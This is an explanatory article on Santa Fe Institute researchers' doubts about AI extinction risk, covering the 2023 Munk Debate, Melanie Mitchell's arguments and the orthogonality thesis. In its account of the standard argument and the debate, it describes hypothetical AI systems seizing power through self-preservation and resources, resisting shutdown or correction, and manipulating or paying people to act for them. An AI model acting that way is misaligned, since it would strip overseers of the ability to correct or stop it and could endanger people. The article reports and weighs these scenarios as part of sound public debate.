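# Santa Fe Institute and complexity researchers' skepticism of AI existential risk

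## Who the skeptics are and what they doubt

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is an independent, nonprofit research center in New Mexico and the best-known home of complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behavior that no single part shows. Several people who work or hold visiting posts there, most visibly the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the institute's president, David Krakauer, have publicly doubted that artificial intelligence could drive humanity extinct. Other researchers, including some who build the most advanced systems, think the danger is real enough to require action now. They disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of damage to civilization so bad that it never recovers.

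### The institute and its subject

Scientists, most of them from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded SFI in 1984 to do theoretical work that fitted no single university department. *Computing complex systems* (Li Vigni, 2025) traces the field's name, "complexity", to SFI and describes how the institute brought together researchers who had been working in isolation. Later institutes copied SFI's methods and much of its organization.

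SFI's researchers look for patterns that recur across systems, from cities to disease networks to financial markets, in which many parts together produce results that no single part plans. An ant colony, for example, finds short paths to food without any ant having a map, and a bank run can cause a sound bank to fail even though no depositor wants that. Li Vigni finds that SFI's researchers work almost entirely with mathematics and computer models, and that very few complexity scientists add empirical studies.

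According to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI In Depth*, about 30 professors and postdocs are in residence at a time, 110 external faculty come from 86 institutions, and more than 1,500 people pass through each year. An SFI "External Professor" therefore has a job somewhere else and does not necessarily speak for the institute.

The Santa Fe Institute has views on AI because intelligence is one of its oldest subjects, and it studies intelligence in unusual places. The research questions in its *David Krakauer* profile include how groups of adaptive agents come up with new ideas and come to understand their world, and how people use languages and artifacts to extend their intelligence and to hand parts of it over. On this view, much of human intelligence lies outside any one person's head. Mitchell takes a similar view in an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell,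 thinking human*. She thinks humans aren't all that general as individuals, and that what generality they have comes more from their social setting than from their separate minds.

Someone who starts there will find it strange to picture a superior intelligence as a single, isolated mind. But the same starting point can also support alarm. SFI itself emphasizes that complex systems behave in surprising and unpredictable ways as a whole, and a large population of interacting AI agents is clearly a complex system, so the field's premises don't settle the question either way.

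### The argument they doubt

Concern that AI could endanger humanity predates the technology. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounts that in the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers raised the danger in 2014, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The subject made front pages again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused his former employers of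 gambling with people's lives.

The case comes in many versions, but most of them share an outline:

1. People build very capable AI systems.
2. Those systems have goals that differ from ours.
3. The systems gain power.
4. Humans cannot correct them.

"Very capable" usually means superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. The systems that prompt the present worry grew out of large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment and then, usually, to converse and do tasks. Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, so AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

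A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behavior steers toward, and the word implies no feelings or malice. In the standard example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

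Power means the ability to change what happens in the world, through money, computers, weapons or influence over people. An AI system might seize power, since self-preservation and resources are useful for reaching nearly any goal (the literature calls such aims instrumental subgoals), or people might give it power. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on societal-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy, and already delegate decisions about whom to kill in war.

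Correction means switching a system off, retraining it or overruling it, all of which companies can do today. Broad and Metz (2026) report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that some experts worry future systems will resist shutdown. Unless systems can resist correction, the argument describes an expensive accident rather than an existential risk, because people who notice a bad goal in time can fix it.

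The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its four steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to keep AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. If this chain were the only route to extinction, the four probabilities would have to average at least 56% (the fourth root of 0.1) to match his estimate. A skeptic who accepts 56% for three of the steps but puts the total at one in a thousand has to give the remaining step about 0.6%, which is a very confident claim. A skeptic who spreads the doubt evenly reaches the same total with 18% at every step. None of these numbers is a measurement, but they show why it matters whether a skeptic has one decisive objection or several moderate ones.

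### The people

Mitchell holds a named professorship at SFI and has worked on machine analogy-making since the 1980s. She thinks science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She also objects to calling AI systems "devious" or "scheming," which she thinks misleads politicians. Such words anthropomorphize the systems, meaning they attribute human traits such as wishes or beliefs to something that may lack them. She told Riley that she is not against AI research. She is something of an exception to Li Vigni's picture of a field that relies on models, since the publication list on her home page, *Melanie Mitchell*, includes experiments that compare people with language models on the same puzzles. One of her co-authors on a 2025 paper about machine wisdom is Yoshua Bengio, among the most prominent scientists who take the risk of extinction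 seriously.

Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist by background, has written with Mitchell on whether language models understand anything, but his emphasis differs from hers. According to the notes for Podrocket's interview with him, *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era*, he sees the greatest threat from AI as cognitive atrophy, a decline in people's ability to think, rather than existential risk.

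Three Santa Fe Institute External Professors, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, have argued with the political scientist Henry Farrell that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, more like writing or markets than like agents with goals of their own. This claim about what the models are bears only indirectly on extinction. Gopnik is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn (Santa Fe Institute profile, *Alison Gopnik*). Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University (faculty page, *Cosma Shalizi*), and Evans works at the University of Chicago. Farrell, the only one of the four who is not an External Professor, works at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (Farrell's *About & CV* page).

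Evans has since said that AI might be "not just a tool" but something that in a sense becomes part of us, a view slightly at odds with the comparison with markets. He was speaking in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, after helping run an SFI working group in September 2026 on symbiogenesis, the evolutionary process in which separate organisms merge into a new form of life. The organizers wanted an alternative to two familiar stories, AI as master and AI as servant.

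Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, was one of his co-organizers. He too is an External Professor at the Santa Fe Institute, according to its *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* profile. Google paid for part of the meeting and has a large stake in how worried the public becomes about AI, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang is a Miller Scholar, a visiting post that the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) gives to artists and humanists as well as scientists. Some accounts describe him as a former scholar, but SFI's *Miller Scholarship* page lists his term as 2022 to 2030. His best-known contribution, the New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter," predates that term. In it, he argued against the intelligence explosion (Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

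Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is an ally of the skeptics but has no known post at SFI. He and Mitchell argued on the same side in the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, and she shares his view that human intelligence is less general than people suppose.

The Santa Fe Institute appears to have no official position on AI existential risk. Its public answers about itself cover funding ethics, donor privacy and diversity, but not AI risk. In a notice for a lecture by Mitchell some years ago, the institute asked whether we should welcome or fear intelligent machines, and left the question open.

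SFI's associates also differ in their views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, an SFI external professor and former Miller Scholar who died in 2024, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is only one sentence long, so his signature is weak evidence of what he thought about the details, and he was a philosopher of mind and evolution, not a professional modeler of complex systems. Still, "complexity researchers' skepticism" describes the views of a group of people, not the finding of a discipline.

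### Four doubts that often travel together

A person who dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI may mean that very powerful AI is not near, that it would not be hostile, that it could not defeat humans, or that the question does not deserve attention now. These claims need different evidence, so a good answer to one may not address the others.

Some skeptics doubt the timing. "We are very far away," Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in September 2026. The same week, the MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS News that what's new is how close we are to being outsmarted, and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project have put superintelligence one to ten years away. Doubts about timing go out of date quickly, and even if they are correct, the problem is only postponed. Skeptics can also hold other doubts without this one. Jerry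 Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and AI entrepreneur, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

Doubting that AI would be hostile is a weak objection, because the standard argument requires only indifference, as in the example of the paperclip maker. Agüera y Arcas made a better objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay he wrote with Richards and two other Montreal academics after the 2023 statement. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to keep humanity going, so they expect mutual benefit to be far more likely than competition.

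That reasoning holds only as long as AI depends on people. The essay concedes that if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. The argument for expecting friendly behavior therefore depends on a forecast that robotics will progress slowly.

Some skeptics doubt that intelligence would give an AI enough power to defeat humanity. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with the ability to get one's way. He says that covering the planet in factories would require planning permission, and that people would file lawsuits and block the bulldozers. Richards and colleagues make the same point by describing "checkpoints" on the way to catastrophe, when people could see the danger and step in. They argue that AI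 cannot hunt us, that data centers need people to build them, and that governments can refuse to give software control of weapons of mass destruction.

The obvious reply is that a clever system would get people to do these things for it. Richards and colleagues anticipate this and answer that society should teach people to spot manipulation by AI, as it already teaches them to spot phishing emails. This is one of the weaker arguments in a careful essay, because they have assumed, for the sake of argument, a system better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and persuasion is a cognitive task. The checkpoints also help only if somebody uses them, which Krueger doubts.

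Unlike the other three doubts, the doubt about attention is compatible with granting that extinction is possible. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but "not an impossibility," and they support some research on it. They deny only that it should rank as a global priority beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year. Humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, they note, although an asteroid strike is a known existential risk. They compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome's importance is its harm times its probability, an infinite harm outweighs everything else, however small its probability.

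This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from a tiny probability. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who claims more than one chance in ten, a probability high enough that his argument doesn't need infinities. He and the essay disagree about the probability, which depends on the questions of timing, goals and power. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a different answer in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said that pandemics weren't a public concern before COVID-19 either, so the time to build institutions is before the danger is plain. Richards and colleagues trust that the checkpoints will give warning first.

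## The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto

Mitchell and LeCun raised several of these doubts at a Munk Debate on June 22, 2023, in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The Munk Debates are a Canadian series on major public issues, and the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." ChatGPT had been released less than seven months earlier, and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI the month before.

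Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion. Tegmark had helped lead that spring's public call for a pause in AI development. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mitchell argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their research on neural networks, so a difference in expertise alone does not explain their disagreement.

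Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then each speaker made a closing statement. The longest written account of their arguments is Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. It conveys the arguments fairly well, but it garbles names and paraphrases throughout, so it is a poor source for quotations. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, also interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and the Canadian news site The Hub published those interviews in the speakers' own words.

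### The case for the motion

Tegmark opened by saying that technology's "blast radius" keeps growing, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. LeCun had proposed making AI safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and refining it. Tegmark replied that this may work for weaker technologies but not for something as powerful as superhuman intelligence.

He described three ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, which he compared in the interview to people cutting down a rainforest for money and driving its species extinct as a by-product. A malicious owner might order an obedient AI to kill people. Or AI might outcompete humans at work and in decision-making until they had handed over control.

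Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, that there is no scientific reason people couldn't build other machines as smart, and that doing so might take from a few years to a few decades. Digital machines would have an advantage over brains, because one computer can share what it learns with many others. He worried about misuse, and about self-preservation as an instrumental subgoal. In the interview, he told Griffiths that a system that acts to preserve itself may also benefit from controlling its surroundings, including people.

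In the same interview, Bengio said he did not think GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was dangerous by itself. He likened it to human intuition without deliberation, producing answers that are usually good but sometimes completely wrong. Recent progress had still changed his mind about the danger, because it had come from more computing power and data, without any new scientific idea. He did not claim to know whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty, but he thought the work should start now, and he pointed to how little governments had done about climate change over several decades.

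Two days after the debate, Bengio (2023) added in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing humans at everything, and without a body, so long as it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it. If he is right, skeptics who argue that machines are safe because they lack some human ability must also show that a catastrophe would require that ability.

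### Two cases against it

Mitchell had already debated AI existential risk in February 2021, when she faced Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in an episode of the Munk Debates podcast, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Russell argued for the motion that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time." The producers' notes to Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* summarize his side as warning that superintelligent machines may come without an off switch, and that people can prevent this by building benevolence and human control into the algorithms early. They summarize the skeptical side as arguing that such fears overrate machines, underrate human thinking, and get in the way of finding out how human intelligence works.

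Language models improved greatly between the two debates, but Mitchell's position hardly changed. She told the Toronto audience that neither a malevolent superintelligence nor a well-meaning one that misreads its orders is realistic for the foreseeable future. She argued that AI systems learn from human-made data and lack the basic understanding of the world that people have. She also noted that AI researchers in the 1950s and 60s had predicted superintelligent machines and had been wrong.

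AI forecasts have underestimated progress as well as overestimated it. Tegmark pointed out in his interview that three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one that superintelligence is far off.

Before the debate, Mitchell told Griffiths that misuse by a bad actor was "the only plausible one" of the scenarios, though she did not believe AI would give such a person a new way to destroy humanity. On stage she said that terrorists could mount a devastating attack without AI, since information on making weapons was already online, and that the complexity of society would hinder them.

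LeCun made a different argument, telling Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem," like making turbojets safe. He said that asking for safe human-level AI before anyone had designed it was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He thought such AI was possible and that engineers would reach it gradually. They would start with a system about as smart as a mouse, run it in a closed environment, check that it behaved, and only then build a smarter one.

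On stage LeCun proposed a design he called objective-driven AI. The system would choose actions that satisfied objectives and safety constraints that people had built in, including something like empathy. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said in his interview that humans and baboons want status because evolution made them social animals with hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear machines with human ambitions, but Bengio's argument about self-preservation applies to any system that plans, even one without ambition, and so it covers the systems LeCun wanted to build.

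LeCun expected people to stop if the engineering failed. He cited the 1950s, when engineers considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets and governments dropped the idea as too dangerous. The precedent is real but not close, because no company was already earning billions of dollars from nuclear cars. Tegmark complained in his interview that commercial pressure had overridden the old advice not to connect powerful AI to the internet or teach it to write code.

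So the two people who opposed the motion disagreed about what was coming. Their differences show up on most of the questions that the debate raised:

| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Can people build human-level AI? | Yes, step by step, once they invent some missing parts | Possible in principle, but not in the foreseeable future |
| Why won't it turn on us? | Engineers will design it to be subservient | It has no desires or agency of its own |
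| What stops people from misusing it? | More people with good intentions will have better AI | AI adds little to existing threats, and society is resilient |

In terms of the four-step argument, Mitchell mainly doubts that anyone will soon build AI capable enough to matter, while LeCun mainly doubts that it would have bad goals or that we would fail to correct it. Their premises conflict. Mitchell loses her main reason for calm if LeCun is right that human-level AI is coming, and if she is right, his safety design is for machines that nobody will build soon.

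This doesn't defeat their side, since either doubt alone could be enough, and a listener who finds both plausible can combine them. If there is a 50% chance that Mitchell is right about the foreseeable future, and a 90% chance that LeCun's engineers succeed if she is wrong, the remaining risk is 5%. That is much lower than some of the other side's estimates but still far from negligible. To consider the risk negligible, a listener has to be almost certain that at least one of them is right.

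### How the speakers talked past each other

Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," according to *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a short commentary that quotes all four speakers. LeCun called the risk negligible and compared it to the risk that an asteroid wipes us out. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, which is still not zero, so both statements can be true. Mitchell gave no number. The motion was that AI "poses" a threat, with no minimum probability specified, so a voter who agreed with LeCun about everything could still have voted for it.

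An AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark listed five ways the debaters talked past each other. The most interesting was over whether a judgment of the risk should assume that people will do the work of preventing a disaster. LeCun thought there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Bengio answered on stage that anyone who proposes solutions believes "there is a problem that needs to be fixed."

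LeCun's own example shows how both could be right. Jet engines pose little danger to passengers today, but an engineer designing one in the 1940s could not have said so, because the engines became safe only through the work of people who took the danger seriously. LeCun was describing the risk that would remain after much successful safety work, while Bengio was explaining why to do that work. They might have agreed on most of this if Griffiths had asked each of them for two probabilities, one with the safety research and one without it. They would still have disagreed about whether companies can be relied on to do the research.

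The speakers also kept straying from the motion to argue about when AI might become dangerous, or whether language models in particular ever would. The motion set no date and named no type of AI. Mitchell's strongest points were about the foreseeable future, which she never defined, and she told Griffiths before the debate that nobody could possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. Strictly, that is a reason to be unsure about the motion rather than to vote against it.

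The debaters' tone also caused confusion. They made real arguments, but often in a way that signaled which side sensible people were on. Mitchell compared alarm about AI with unfounded speculation about the risks of vaccines. Bengio brought up fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they were doing. Both comparisons contain a fair point, hers about evidence and his about companies whose interests differ from society's. But they also push listeners who dislike oil companies or opponents of vaccines toward one side for reasons unrelated to AI.

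The speakers also mixed policy into the debate. The side opposing the motion argued that nobody had demonstrated a risk that required a pause or moratorium, and Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before release, as drug companies do. Someone can believe the risk is serious but think a pause would be useless, or want strict testing even if they think the risk is small. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a motion about slowing down AI research, or about releasing the most advanced models as open source, would have been better. Such a motion would at least have required the speakers to disagree.

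Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as disinformation and bias. Whatever its merits, this claim is about what people should pay attention to, not whether a danger exists, which was the subject of the motion.

Most of these confusions come from the motion, which gave no probability or date and did not define the technology. Each of the four scientists assumed a probability, date and definition that suited their case. Griffiths offered Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it specified only how bad the outcome had to be, not how likely.

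### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. When asked whether they might change their minds, 92% said yes, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. The side that gains support over the evening wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell could win even if most of the audience still disagreed with them.

The audience was supposed to vote again by phone at the end, but the voting system failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, saw no clear majority, and said they would call it a draw for now. He promised that everyone who had bought a ticket would get a ballot by email within 24 hours.

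The first figures to appear were 61% for and 39% against, but the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, puts the swing at four points. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but three when both figures are rounded first.

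A swing this small is almost no evidence of whether LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone. The number of people who answered the email is unknown. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, chance alone could move the result by about four points in either direction. They probably weren't a random sample. People who answer an email about a debate may well differ from people who hold up a phone when a moderator asks, and because the ballots went to ticket buyers, their guests may never have received one. The early and final figures also differ by three points, as much as the swing itself.

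Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change, not the share of people who switched. If 20% of the audience had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 17% had switched the other way, the net change would be three points, although 37% had changed sides. We can't tell from the totals whether that happened or whether nearly everyone kept their original view.

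### A partisan verdict and a correction

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, tried to explain why the side he favored had done worse than he expected. He acknowledged his bias and counted himself among the 8% who would not have changed their minds. He thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments, while LeCun and Mitchell had mostly offered rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology and things turned out fine.

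Von Wendt suggested, in what he called a highly speculative explanation, that the split between LeCun and Mitchell helped their side. Mitchell dismissed the whole idea as ungrounded speculation. LeCun looked moderate next to her because he granted that superhuman AI was possible and said only that nobody would be foolish enough to build an unsafe one. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, so neither made the other look moderate. Von Wendt concluded that his side should send speakers with a wider range of views next time.

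The theory is interesting, but the shift may not have happened. He had some other evidence for it. He counted the raised hands of the people seated behind the stage, who were visible in the video, and found almost a tie. But they were a small part of the audience, and nobody had counted the same group's hands before the debate.

Other people who followed the debate had nearly the opposite impression, though such verdicts mostly reflect what the reviewers already believed. One reader replied to von Wendt that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men, though the same reader ended up slightly closer to Bengio's view. *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, a podcast episode, sided firmly with Mitchell and criticized Bengio for relying more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from current systems.

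In a table of the four positions, von Wendt's article also mistakenly listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50%. Bengio replied under the article that the figure was for superhuman AI, not existential risk. It wasn't really his own estimate, either, but came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop, where most of the researchers had little or no exposure to AI safety. Von Wendt corrected the table.

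The chance of building superhuman AI is easy to confuse with the chance of catastrophe, but building it is only the first step in the argument for extinction. If the chance of building it is 10 to 50%, and the chance that it then leads to catastrophe is, for illustration, 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1 to 5%.

Bengio also corrected a smaller point. Von Wendt had written that Bengio and Tegmark could draw on two decades of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Bengio replied that he had read a few papers on AI safety over about ten years and had only recently begun to write about it. He is a leading authority on neural networks, but in June 2023 he was new to the question being debated. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he mentioned that he had since taken part in numerous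 debates, many of them with LeCun.

### LeCun's five-year bet

In his interview before the debate, LeCun also said, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear." An autoregressive model feeds each word it writes back in as input before it chooses the next. LeCun expected other systems to replace these models because they would be easier to control and might be able to reason and plan, which he said the models of 2023 could not do.

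The five years end in June 2028, and as of October 2026 the bet looks likely to lose. As far as their makers disclose, the leading AI systems are still built around autoregressive language models, and far more people use them than in 2023. Developers have kept these models and improved their reasoning by training them to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

LeCun's later position is narrower. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he calls language models useful technology but a dead end as a route to superintelligence. He favors an architecture called JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, so that it can ignore details that no system could predict. He may be right about superintelligence, but nobody can judge that yet. This claim differs from the one he made in Toronto, because a useful technology has no particular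 reason to disappear.

The other side also had trouble with dates. Tegmark argued that the matter was imminent by telling Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, "or maybe even next year." He was reporting their prediction rather than making his own, but those years have passed without superhuman intelligence.

Much of LeCun's reassurance depended on his bet. He told Griffiths that models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he expected people to abandon them and because he had a better design, although nobody had built it and he said he didn't know whether it would work. If language models survive past 2028 and keep improving, his remaining defense is that they will stall before they reach human level. If they do reach it, his view that they would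 be unsafe supports the motion he opposed.

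## Whether general intelligence can come apart from human values and common sense

Besides her doubts about timing, Mitchell has an argument that doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. She thinks a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity would also have enough common sense to see that people don't want to be turned into paperclips. She is disputing the second step of the argument for extinction, that very capable systems will have goals that differ from ours.

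### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell (2019) replied to a book by Stuart Russell, who later debated her on the Munk podcast, in a New York Times piece titled *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and which decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that it would be strange for a machine to surpass people at everything, including social skills, and keep all of a computer's speed and precision, yet lack the common sense to notice what is wrong with its plan.

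Her reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and nobody can easily separate it from emotions, desires and a sense of self.
2. General intelligence in a machine would be integrated in much the same way.
3. So people could not simply insert a goal into such a machine. Its goals would develop along with its common sense, values and social judgment, as a result of living in human society.
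4. Those values and that judgment would restrain how it pursued its goals.
5. So it would not wipe out humanity for the sake of paperclips or carbon dioxide.

The first premise has decent support. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on having a body. Neuroscientists have found that the brain systems for thinking are richly linked to those for sensing and moving, and psychologists have found that many abstract concepts draw on physical experience.

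The second premise is much harder to support, because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence that anyone can study. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that she believed it but "can't prove it." *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop she led, summarizes a more careful version, that it would be too hasty to assume the limits of human thinking are mere quirks, since any generally intelligent system may need some of them. That's reasonable, but the reassuring conclusion depends on assuming that every such system needs them, which would be equally hasty.

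Mitchell also borrowed a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not," because your neurons do elaborate calculations that you can't use to add up a grocery bill. He was half right, in that language models make mistakes in long sums when they work them out in words, even though the chips they run on do arithmetic very fast. But a model can also do fast arithmetic by writing and running a short program.

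The fourth premise has a different problem, which is that even if Mitchell is right about integration and a superintelligence would have values of some kind, those values might not protect us. People have emotions, common sense and a social upbringing, and some of them have ordered massacres. Most of us also understand that chickens would rather not live in small cages, but many are still kept in them.

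In December 2022, she concluded in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that without a better understanding of what intelligence is, and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, "we cannot even define the problem" of alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the reassurance, because without knowing how separable intelligence is from values, nobody can be confident that a superintelligence would have good ones.

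### The four fallacies

Mitchell's 2021 paper is mainly about why people keep predicting human-level AI too early. She starts with the self-driving cars that several companies promised for 2020, then describes four fallacies she thinks lead to such predictions.

The first fallacy Mitchell describes is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program counts as a step toward general intelligence. People said this about the chess computer Deep Blue. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. If she is right, general AI may be further off than it looks, but she gives no reason here to think it would be safe.

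The second fallacy is to assume that what is easy for us is easy for machines, and that what is hard for us is hard for them. Google DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is far harder for a computer. This argument also concerns when machines will acquire abilities, and it isn't reassuring, because the abilities in stories of catastrophe, such as finding security flaws in software or designing a virus, are hard for people, but a machine might acquire them long before it could play charades.

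The third is the "wishful mnemonic," a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the labels. He suggested that they call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's boast that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Such words make progress look greater than it is, which again affects estimates of timing.

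The third fallacy also has some bearing on extinction, because the argument for extinction uses the word "goal." Mitchell objects to the statement that the Go program AlphaGo had the goal of beating the best human players. But AlphaGo would play just as well if its goal were called "G0035." As long as "goal" means only the outcome that a system's behavior steers toward, renaming it does not weaken the argument.

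Only the fourth fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, bears directly on extinction. It also affects predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, because it leads people to think that hardware as powerful as a brain, plus the right software, would be enough. Mitchell cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who once said that artificial networks were a few orders of magnitude too small to understand documents as people do, and that "the hardware people will fix that." She also uses the fallacy against Bostrom and Russell, saying that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our objectives.

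### Possible and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell was attacking, is more modest than its reputation suggests. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds only that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and an agent can use that skill to pursue any goal.

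Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be brilliant at planning, and would presumably schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

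In the 2021 podcast, Mitchell said that we would be wrong to call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on that debate, suggests that by "intelligent" Russell meant able to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful.

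This criticism is slightly unfair to Mitchell, who also makes the factual claim that general intelligence goes together with human values and common sense. But it exposes a weakness in arguing from the meaning of the word "intelligence". If a machine that destroys the world doesn't count as truly intelligent, we need to worry about machines that aren't truly intelligent.

Still, the thesis establishes only that dangerous combinations are possible. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that although almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal need not be easy in practice. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, stresses a similar hedge in that book, where Bostrom writes that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. The thesis refutes the view that intelligence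 guarantees good values, but it gives no probability that an actual superintelligence would have bad ones.

Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood in the same paper. He says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, than one with humanlike values. This was plausible in 2012 because people often pictured programmers writing an AI's goal in code, and "count the sand" is much easier to write that way than a definition of a good life.

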